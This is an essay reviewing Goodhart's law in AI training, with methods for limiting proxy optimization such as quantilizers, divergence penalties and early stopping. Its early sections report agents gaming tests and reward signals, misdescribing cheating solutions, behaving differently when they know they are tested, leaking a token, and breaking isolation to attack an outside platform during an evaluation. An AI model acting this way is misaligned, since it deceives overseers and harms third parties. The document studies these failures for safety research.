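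Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents could pass the tasks only by cheating, so the percentages don't indicate how often agents cheat in normal work. But with the model and proxy unchanged, agents went from rarely exploiting the proxy to nearly always doing so because of what was in a shared file. An estimate of a model's breaking point based on tests of single agents could therefore be badly wrong for a team.

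Agents can do much more harm when they go beyond their assigned task to pursue a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had nothing to do with the evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

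### Do stronger models exploit their scoring more often?

If more capable models simply found more faults, cheating would increase with each generation, and for a while it did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of passing attempts at public tests for AI agents. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it calculated the share of passed tasks on which a model had demonstrably cheated.

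| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the cheating consisted of looking up the official solution in the project's history. While cheating rates were rising, newer models also cheated on many tasks where older ones had not. The rates then fell sharply within a single release. Part of this drop comes from counting only passed tasks, since a model that stops cheating may fail a task, which then isn't counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate fell from 67 to 11 per cent. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the models may have differed in what they could access during the tests.

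Other measurements vary just as much:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and, as Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.
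- In tests that the safety company Gray Swan published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Differences this large between models of the same period suggest that capability matters less than how a developer trains its models.

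The size of the task matters too. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not a second set of tests that used the features together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, but among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorized the test inputs. Letting agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

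The gap includes honest mistakes as well as cheating, since a weak model may try to build a working program and fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that weak models cheat more. Both problems can mislead a developer who relies on those tests. For a task of a given size, visible tests are a more trustworthy proxy when the model is stronger, but developers also give stronger models bigger tasks.

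Low rates of cheating are harder to interpret when a model behaves differently under test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative experiments that added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Across a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about a tenth of attempts, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But in some of the attempts where it cheated, it misdescribed its solution so plausibly that peralice at first suspected the grader had raised a false alarm.

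### Have trained models pursued proxies without catastrophe?

Developers have optimized language models against flawed reward models and incomplete tests for years, and so far the resulting models are much more useful than the ones they started from. Anyone who used the universal objection in 2022 to predict that this training would make models worse than useless would have been wrong. The newest models from two leading developers also seem to exploit their scoring less than their predecessors did, despite being more capable, so more capable models don't necessarily exploit it more.

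The GPT-4o update and the cheating on coding tests count against the claim that these proxies work well, but not against the weaker claim that they avoid catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is more serious, because the isolation meant to contain the agents failed and outsiders were harmed. Before the break-in, a sceptic could dismiss much of the evidence as artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) identifies whether such behaviour would occur under natural conditions as the key uncertainty. The break-in happened during an evaluation, which isn't ordinary use either, but no researcher had set out to make the agents attack another company.

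The good record also partly reflects repairs. OpenAI withdrew its update, and Luo and colleagues closed the loopholes they studied in three tasks. In one of those tasks, an early repair blocked the exploit they had recorded, but a later attempt reached the same protected information by another route. If such repairs kept the failures small, the record supports optimism about stronger models only as long as people can still find the faults in time.

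There is also no steady trend to extrapolate. Someone who had measured only GPT-5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro would have been far too confident about GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's zero is more encouraging, but it could reflect better training, tighter restrictions on what the model could access, or the model recognizing that it was being tested. Only better training would make its successor safer in ordinary use.

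## How can the optimization of a proxy be limited?

Developers who can't find every fault in a proxy can still make the faults harder for a system to reach. Most methods keep the system close to a reference policy, such as an ordinary language model or recorded human behaviour. This helps because people have mostly checked the proxy on ordinary behaviour, which rarely causes disasters. But some measures of closeness allow far worse outcomes than others.

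### Picking at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of what the reference policy would do, ranked by proxy score, instead of taking the option with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates, which it could do by making another fatal illness more common. A system that maximizes its score might choose that plan, but a quantilizer based on human behaviour is much less likely to, because people would hardly ever try it.

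Selecting the top fraction raises the total probability of the surviving options from q to 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(x) is the reference policy's probability of picking option x and P(x) is the quantilizer's, then for every option

P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q

The same bound applies to any group of options, including all those that would cause a disaster. Suppose q is 1 per cent and ordinary behaviour causes a disaster in one decision out of a million. The quantilizer's risk is then at most 100 times as high, or 1 in 10,000 per decision. The developer doesn't have to know what the disaster would be or why the proxy might favour it.

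Taylor also showed that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any method with this kind of guarantee. If expected harm must not rise more than 100-fold, whatever the harm turns out to be, then no option may become more than 100 times as likely, because that option might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within this limit by making the best-scoring options 100 times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1.

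Best-of-n has the same kind of bound, with a factor of n. An answer can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n·Q(x). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers tie:

P(x) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

Here F is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores lower. If a one-in-a-million disaster has the highest possible score, it will be the top-scoring of 100 draws almost exactly once in 10,000 times. A developer who samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score therefore already has roughly the protection of a 1 per cent quantilizer.

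### Why a KL penalty can miss rare extremes

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n, so developers usually add a penalty for moving. They train the model to maximize

E[U] − β·KL(P‖Q)

where E[U] is the average proxy score and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β = 1, an answer that scores 5 points more than another gains a factor of 148 on it. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

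The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these factors, and logarithms grow slowly. A policy can therefore make a few answers enormously more likely and still have a small divergence. Suppose a policy raises the chance of a disaster from p to P and otherwise behaves as before. Its divergence is

P·log(P/p) + (1 − P)·log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

A 1 per cent quantilizer uses 4.6 nats. Another policy could use the same amount to raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 38 per cent.

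*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the problem is worse when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above t is t^−2.5. A policy behaves normally most of the time, but with probability 10/t it gives an answer with error above t.

| Error threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 17 | 0.12 |
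| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 17 | 0.000025 |

As t grows, the policy cheats less often but more extremely. The gain in score stays the same while the penalty shrinks to almost nothing. The policy could gain 100 times as much by cheating 100 times as often at each threshold above 1,000, and the penalty would still vanish as t grew. If the errors are independent of true value, the answers with huge errors are no better than average, so none of this gain in score is a gain in true value. This is impossible with light-tailed error, because a small divergence then allows only a small gain in score.

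The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Other policies also score highly, and according to the paper, training would more likely let the divergence grow along with the score, which could raise the true value. Such policies also can't exist if the reward has an upper limit.

The same paper tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores looked roughly normal in two of three tests, and the third, which gave random text to the larger model, was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found none that scored high enough to make the trick worthwhile. If a model produced the best text from that search 1 per cent of the time, it would use about 13 nats, roughly as much as picking the best of a million draws, and its average score would rise by only 0.02.

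These results suggest that the models' errors were light-tailed, though probably not independent of true value. Light tails also don't rule out high-scoring nonsense, such as the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. But an ordinary model would almost never write that gibberish, so a KL penalty strongly discourages it.

### Counting large changes more heavily

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. If L = P/Q is the factor by which optimization has changed an option's probability, then

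χ² = average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy

The χ² divergence squares the factor instead of taking its logarithm, so it penalizes large increases heavily. In the three rows of the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 3,200, 32,000 and 316,000. It rises as the cheating gets rarer and more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

A 1 per cent quantilizer has a χ² of 99. The next table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow such a quantilizer. It shows the highest risk each limit permits for a disaster that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million decisions.

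| Limit | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| No option more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| χ² of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the divergence measures. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation, but a small difference in actions can lead to very different situations, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly at the edge of a cliff. They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If a system makes only one decision, such as choosing a whole answer, the two comparisons are the same.

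This leads to a guarantee about the true reward. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that under the reference policy both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

proxy = r · true reward + √(1 − r²) · error

where the error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. Moving to a new policy can't raise the average of such an error by more than √χ². So if optimization raises the average proxy by G, it raises the average true reward by at least

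( G − √(1 − r²)·√χ² ) / r

The method trains the system to maximize the part in brackets. If its value is above zero, the system is certain to do better than the reference policy. This holds even if the errors have heavy tails and are worst for bad options, as long as the variance of the errors is finite.

But such a general guarantee requires a very good proxy. The next table gives the required correlation for a quantilizer whose proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

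| Selection | Gain in proxy G | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 31.6 | 0.994 |

A proxy with a lower correlation may still work. If the error is independent and normal, selection helps at any positive correlation. But a developer who knows only the correlation can't rule out a net loss. The guarantee also disappears if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

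Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model. In the traffic task, the proxy was the cars' average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but policies trained to optimize it without a limit did worse than the reference policy. With a limit on occupancy measures, the trained policies beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than the KL penalty, and its results depended less on its exact size.

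### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. In the same units as before, they find that the worst possible gain is

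r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²)

This is above zero for exactly the same policies as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so it doesn't certify any new ones. But it is the exact worst case, and maximizing it can lead to a different policy. The table compares the two methods on the four earlier tasks and a simple game about watering tomatoes. Zero is the reference policy's performance.

| Task | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
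|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five tasks, usually by a lot, but lowered the true reward in three of them. Nearly all the policies produced by the two methods beat the reference policy, but none was certain to, because every worst case was still negative. The worst cases also leave out situations that the reference policy never reached, where the true reward could be anything.

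Knowing more about the true reward helps. In another version, Liu and colleagues assume the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with unknown weights. The worst case was then positive in the two tasks where they tried this (0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic). But even this method is vulnerable when the proxy omits something people care about. When the true reward could also depend on features missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of pandemic measures, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

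The biggest practical difficulty is choosing r, because nobody can calculate the correlation without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst case. In the traffic task, training with r at 0.3 or 0.4 clearly beat the reference policy, but training with 0.1, 0.2 or any value they tried from 0.5 to 0.8 did worse than it. Both methods also have to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, which they do by training a second network to tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier work had trained this network too little. Training it more thoroughly cut the time that the traffic policy spent in situations the reference policy never reached by about half.

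### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer can also stop optimizing before the proxy reaches its maximum. If measuring the true reward during training is impossible or too expensive, the developer needs another way to decide when to stop. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) provides one by representing rewards as arrows, as Skalse and colleagues' proof does, with θ as the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

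Training first follows the proxy arrow, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. Each time the path reaches a flat side of the set of policies, it has to turn and continue along that side, which takes it further from the direction of the proxy arrow. The true reward falls once the angle between the path and the true reward's arrow exceeds 90 degrees.

To measure how often optimizing a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and random decision problems, with random true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases as optimization got stronger. This shows that a decline isn't inevitable, even when nobody has designed the proxy carefully. The percentage isn't an estimate for language models, because these rewards don't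 resemble those in real training.

The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the path makes an angle φ with the proxy arrow, and the arrow has length 1. Moving one unit along the path then raises the proxy by cos φ. The true reward's arrow is at most θ away from the proxy's, so it is at most φ + θ away from the path. The true reward can't fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as

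cos φ ≥ sin θ

The developer should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ. If θ is at most 30 degrees, that means stopping when the proxy rises less than half as fast as it did at the start. The gain won't recover, because the path only turns further away from the proxy arrow.

This rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it is very cautious. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the path has turned 70 degrees away from the proxy arrow. The proxy still rises by 0.34 per unit, but the rule requires stopping. If the true reward's arrow is on the far side of the proxy's, it is 100 degrees from the path, and continuing would lower the true reward by 0.17 per unit. But if it is on the near side, it is 40 degrees from the path, and continuing would raise the true reward by 0.77 per unit.

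Stopping early reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the type and size of the world. In the four-fifths of cases where the true reward never declined, stopping early couldn't have helped. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The method also fails if the developer underestimates θ, and can then do as badly as optimizing without a limit.

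### How good does the reference policy have to be?

Quantilizers, best-of-n and divergence penalties all limit risk relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a disaster in one decision out of 100, and the proxy scores that disaster highly, a 1 per cent quantilizer might cause it in every decision.

The same limits apply to success. If an ordinary model would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a 1 per cent quantilizer will find it at most once in 10 million. A developer who wants a higher success rate can improve the reference policy, for example by training it on better examples, but the new policy needs its own safety record.

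The quantilizer's guarantee also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only do harm. Suppose 99 of every 100 ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1, and the remaining one has a hidden harm of 99. The hidden effects of ordinary behaviour then average to zero. But if the harmful action has the highest proxy score, a 1 per cent quantilizer will always choose it and lose 99 each time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden benefits and harms can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

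Early stopping depends much less on the reference policy. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, training started from completely random behaviour. But early stopping only ensures that the true reward doesn't fall as training continues, so it doesn't make a bad starting point safe.

### What does caution cost?

A developer who only wants better answers than usual can limit the number of draws and lose little. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner of n draws beats a single ordinary answer, as judged by the proxy, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. When ties are negligible, the winner's rate is 90 per cent for 9 draws, 99 per cent for 99 and 99.9 per cent for 999. Going from 9 draws to 999 therefore makes the winner beat an ordinary answer only about 10 percentage points more often, while the bound on rare disasters becomes 111 times weaker. Limiting draws sacrifices much more in tasks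 where the best answer is worth far more than a good one, such as looking for a new drug.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, so a system trained only on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the robot fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the system trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever.

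Quantilizers based on human play did better than full optimization in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human play only at hopping, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of examples. In the other two tasks, including pinball, they did slightly worse than imitation. The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's systems learned to approximate one from a limited number of games. There were only 380 games of pinball, so the top 1 per cent was about four games.

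### How do the limits hold up over many decisions?

A risk of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable for one decision, but many systems make thousands. If a 1 per cent quantilizer makes 1,000 independent decisions at that level of risk, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Ordinary behaviour would have a risk of about 0.1 per cent over the same period. If q were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the quantilizer's risk would be at most about 1 per cent.

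Disasters that take several steps are harder to prevent, because a limit on each decision doesn't stop a sequence of actions that each look normal. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each of them one time in ten. That policy would complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts. But if each action has the highest proxy score at its step, a 1 per cent quantilizer applied to each decision will take all ten with certainty.

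The developer could apply the limit to whole plans instead. A 1 per cent quantilizer would then complete the dangerous sequence at most once in 100 million attempts. But this leaves very little optimization for each decision. Suppose a plan has 1,000 decisions whose proxy scores are independent and normally distributed. Choosing from the top 1 per cent at every decision raises the total score by 2,665 standard deviations of a single decision's score. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of whole plans raises it by 84, about 3 per cent as much.

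Divergence penalties involve the same choice. If a policy moves 0.1 nats on each of 1,000 independent decisions, it moves 100 nats overall, far more than best-of-n can reach in practice. Occupancy measures help because they account for where a policy's actions lead over a whole run. But they can detect a dangerous sequence only if the description of each situation includes the earlier steps that matter.

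Limits also weaken when developers optimize a model repeatedly and use each new version as the next reference policy. If each round makes a disaster 100 times as likely, a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain after three rounds, even though each round stayed within its limit. To prevent this, developers have to measure the total distance from a reference policy whose safety they have checked.

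## Is the objection better read as a demand to limit optimization?

Quantilizers, divergence penalties and early stopping are all based on the assumption that a faulty proxy can still be useful if it isn't optimized too strongly. Someone who rejects every proposal that relies on a proxy has no reason to use these methods. But a critic can share the worry behind the universal objection without rejecting every such proposal. On this reading, "every proxy breaks under strong optimization" is a reason to ask how much optimization a proposal's proxy can take, and to require the developer to stay below that amount.

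On the weak reading, each goal becomes dangerous to optimize beyond some point. This is enough to justify asking whether a proposed system would pass that point, but rejecting the proposal requires an estimate of where the point lies and some evidence that the system will pass it.

### The fullest case for a limit

Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that all general-purpose AI needs such a limit. They begin with a common assumption, that a model trained on an objective ends up satisfying it. In fact it falls short of the best possible result by the sum of three errors:

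shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Suppose a developer trains a model to recognize insects in photographs. Approximation error arises if the model is too small to represent the best rule. If most of the training photographs show insects on leaves, the model may learn to look for leaves, which is estimation error. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all of them are zero, which doesn't happen in practice.

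The objective also doesn't match what the developer wants, because it has to be an explicit formula, while human preferences are vague, depend on context and often contradict each other. Learning a reward model from people's ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because the reward model is also trained and has the same errors.

The paper then discusses results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the effect of strong optimization depends on whether the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the goal. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can work out in advance how heavy the error's tail is or where the breaking point is. The paper concludes that the harmful case is "a plausible default".

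The argument's last step is that training for performance favours systems that resist restrictions, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on and gains resources. Beyond some level of capability, people could no longer contain such systems, and nobody can locate that level in advance. The conclusion is that developers should limit optimization on principle, by stopping training early or by using a model too small to be optimized further.

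### Do training errors make a model dangerous?

Each of these remedies increases one of the training errors. Stopping early increases optimization error, and using a smaller model increases approximation error. The paper gives early stopping as an example of optimization error that developers introduce deliberately.

This weakens the opening of the argument, though it isn't a contradiction. If falling short of a faulty objective can protect people, the fact that every model falls short of its objective doesn't show that any model is dangerous. Estimation error is the more serious worry because it changes what the training aims at. A model that looks for leaves will get better at finding them the longer it trains.

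### From "we can't tell" to "probably harmful"

Not knowing whether strong optimization will help or harm is no reason to expect harm. The paper's reason for expecting harm is that a proxy for complicated preferences leaves many qualities unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. According to the paper, strong optimization avoids harm only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely.

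That condition is too strict. When the true value and the error are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the error's tail is no thinner than the true value's, yet the true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

Having many sources of error doesn't create a heavy tail either. Suppose a proxy's error is the sum of 100 independent normal errors, each with the same variance as the true value. The sum is also normal. If we pick the draw with the highest proxy score, its expected true value is 0.32 standard deviations above average with a thousand draws and 0.48 with a million. With only one of those errors, the figures would be 2.29 and 3.44. The extra errors make the proxy much weaker but not harmful, since selecting from more draws still raises the expected true value.

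A better argument for the paper's conclusion is that a single heavy-tailed source of error can dominate the highest scores. If each source has an independent 5 per cent chance of being heavy-tailed, 10 sources have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, and 100 sources have a 99.4 per cent chance. But the true goal also has many parts, and if one of them has a still heavier tail, the proxy remains useful.

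Developers can also detect some of the errors. People can often recognize a bad answer without having a formula for a good one, so developers can inspect the answers a proxy scores highest. But a test with a thousand draws can't teach them about errors that only a million draws would reach. It is therefore reasonable to suspect harm from optimization far beyond anything a developer has tested, though the paper doesn't establish harm as the default.

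The case for a limit may not need that step. Suppose further optimization gains 1 unit if it goes well and loses L units if it doesn't. Optimizing further is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1/(1 + L). This threshold is 10 per cent when the loss is 9 times the gain, and 0.1 per cent when it is 999 times the gain. So a developer can have good reason to stop even when harm is unlikely, if the loss would be enormous.

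Whether the harm would be enormous depends on the claims about agents that resist control, not on Goodhart's law. The paper makes its conclusion conditional on those claims and notes that some critics dispute them. The same ignorance about tails would justify much less caution for a system that only recommends films.

If developers can't locate the breaking point, they also can't tell whether stopping at a particular moment leaves a safety margin, and the paper doesn't say how early is early enough. A quantilizer partly avoids this problem because it caps the risk of disaster even if nobody knows where the breaking point is. Developers can also approach the breaking point gradually and measure as they go. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n held well beyond the range in which they had chosen it. But they had a gold model to stand in for the true goal, while a developer working with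 real preferences has only samples of human judgement.

### Four questions for one proposal

Suppose a company wants to improve a customer-service assistant by optimizing it against a reward model. A critic who takes the objection as universal can reject the plan at once, but one who reads it as a demand to limit optimization has to ask about the plan's details.

The company might draw 16 answers to each question and send the customer the one with the highest score, which amounts to 1.8 nats of optimization. Or it might use reinforcement learning, which can optimize much more strongly.

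The amount of optimization limits how common a rare error can become. Suppose the reward model gives very high scores to answers that promise a refund the customer isn't owed, and the assistant ordinarily makes such a promise once in 10,000 answers. Best-of-16 sampling can raise that to at most 16 in 10,000. Reinforcement learning that moves the model a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the original could make it give the false promise every time.

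**What signs would appear before the breaking point?** The company could have people check 500 answers at each stage of training. If 1 per cent of answers contain false promises, the check has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If 16 in 10,000 do, the chance is only 55 per cent. The people checking must also recognize the fault; OpenAI's tests, for example, missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A breaking point can also move after release, because a widely used system changes how people behave. *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions this effect but leaves it out of its main argument.

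**Can the company undo the damage?** It can honour the mistaken refunds, apologize and restore an earlier version of the model. But if it used the same reward model to train an agent that can delete customer records, one bad action might be permanent. That agent would need a stricter limit on optimization even if its proxy were equally accurate.

These answers could satisfy the critic about best-of-16 sampling and still count against long reinforcement learning, even with the same proxy. We can't use the universal objection to distinguish between the two plans.

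The demand becomes the universal objection again if the critic requires proof that a reward model has no serious fault anywhere. No developer can prove that, so every proposal would fail, and so would every school and company held to the same standard. A fairer standard depends on what is at stake. If a developer can't say which errors the optimization might reach, that matters little for a system that handles refunds but a great deal for an agent that could do permanent harm.

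### Can developers afford a limit?

The most obvious drawback of limiting optimization is reduced capability. Limits that keep a system close to ordinary behaviour also keep it from succeeding at tasks where ordinary behaviour nearly always fails, and those tasks are often the reason for building a powerful system.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose one party uses AI to place its election advertisements. The other party now has to beat that system, which is harder than winning the election used to be. A limit that left plenty of room for the old goal may be too tight for the new one. Pessimists about AI expect competition to keep pushing people towards harder goals, even if no one wanted stronger optimization to begin with.

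A company that notices it has optimized past the breaking point will stop for its own sake, because by definition it is getting less of what it wanted. This incentive fails when the decline is hard to see, or when the true goal includes avoiding harm to other people that the company doesn't pay for. In those cases each company gains by going further than its rivals, so a limit has to bind all of them.

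Such agreement has been hard to reach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though consensus might be difficult. Even talking about coordination carries legal risk. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Altman helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

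### Is the limit just another proxy?

A developer who limits KL divergence to achieve safety is using a measurable quantity as a proxy for safety. Arbital's article already raised this problem when it warned of loopholes in the definition of "mild" optimization. A KL limit has such a loophole because it allows some rare disasters to become common.

A proxy becomes unreliable when something searches for high scores on it. If a separate program draws 16 answers and then stops, the model can't increase the number of draws unless it can alter the program. A divergence penalty is more vulnerable, because training directly rewards a low measured divergence. If a second network estimates the divergence, training can exploit that network's mistakes. A fixed cap that the system can't influence is therefore safer than a penalty that is part of the score.

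People can still game a cap on optimization. If a law limited the computing power used in training, companies would look for ways to get more optimization out of each unit. Regulators would then have to revise the limit from time to time, as they do with tax rules.

A limited system might also get a stronger one to do the work. Suppose programmers solve one task in 100 by writing a program that searches millions of options. A 1 per cent quantilizer based on their behaviour could then use such a search every time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* raises a larger version of this concern, in which AI systems that already pursue slightly wrong goals carry out the research that produces their successors. Developers can respond by counting the searches a system's tools perform and cutting off its access to other systems. But they then have to enforce the limit across the system, its tools and its access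 to other systems, which is harder than enforcing a setting in one training run.

### A limit can prove too much as well

Some proxies remain reliable under enormous optimization. A cap on the search for formal proofs could have prevented Levent Alpöge and Claude from proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and it wouldn't have made the proofs Lean accepts any more reliable. An argument that every proxy needs a strict limit would apply to that search as well as to dangerous ones.

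*Take Goodhart Seriously* avoids part of this problem by limiting its claim to general-purpose systems, whose goals are especially hard to specify. But general-purpose models also write Lean proofs, so a limit on training them would still restrict that safe use. The argument would be stronger if it called for limits on how hard particular proxies are optimized and on what a system can affect while pursuing them.

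An agent can also pursue a sound proxy in unsafe ways. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an internal model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. A proof checker can guarantee that an accepted proof is valid, but it doesn't restrict what else an agent does while searching for one. In that case, it is appropriate to limit the agent's internet access, and the search for proofs can continue.

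### Improving the proxy as optimization grows

A developer could also leave the optimization unlimited and repair the proxy each time results start to get worse. Retraining a reward model during reinforcement learning works this way, and it does allow more optimization before results get worse.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, once there is plenty of data, each extra nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons between answers, so ten extra nats require about 22,000 times as many. Better reward models might use the data more efficiently, but a developer who relies only on collecting more ratings will soon run out of people to provide them.

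Repairing a proxy also requires a limit on optimization. The developer has to pause while people find and fix the fault, and the fault has to show up before it does permanent damage. Improving the proxy therefore changes where the limit should be but doesn't remove the need for one.

### Systems that don't maximize anything

The alignment researcher Alex Turner questions whether a safe system needs an evaluation that stays accurate under strong optimization, a requirement sometimes called robust grading. When someone wants a good relationship, their values influence which plans they think of. They don't search for whatever would most strongly activate their idea of a good relationship, and they don't want to find a plan whose only merit is that it would fool them. Turner thinks AI systems could have values like these, which would guide their decisions without having to withstand a search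 for the highest score.

Turner also warns against inferring what a process will produce from what it selects for. Natural selection would have rewarded wolves that grew sniper rifles, but none exist because evolution had no way to produce them. Similarly, an exploit that would earn a perfect score is harmless if training never reaches it.

One reply is that people do sometimes search for high scores. A person trying to write an outstanding essay looks for what would be best by their own standard, not for what is typical. Difficult tasks may require AI systems to search in the same way.

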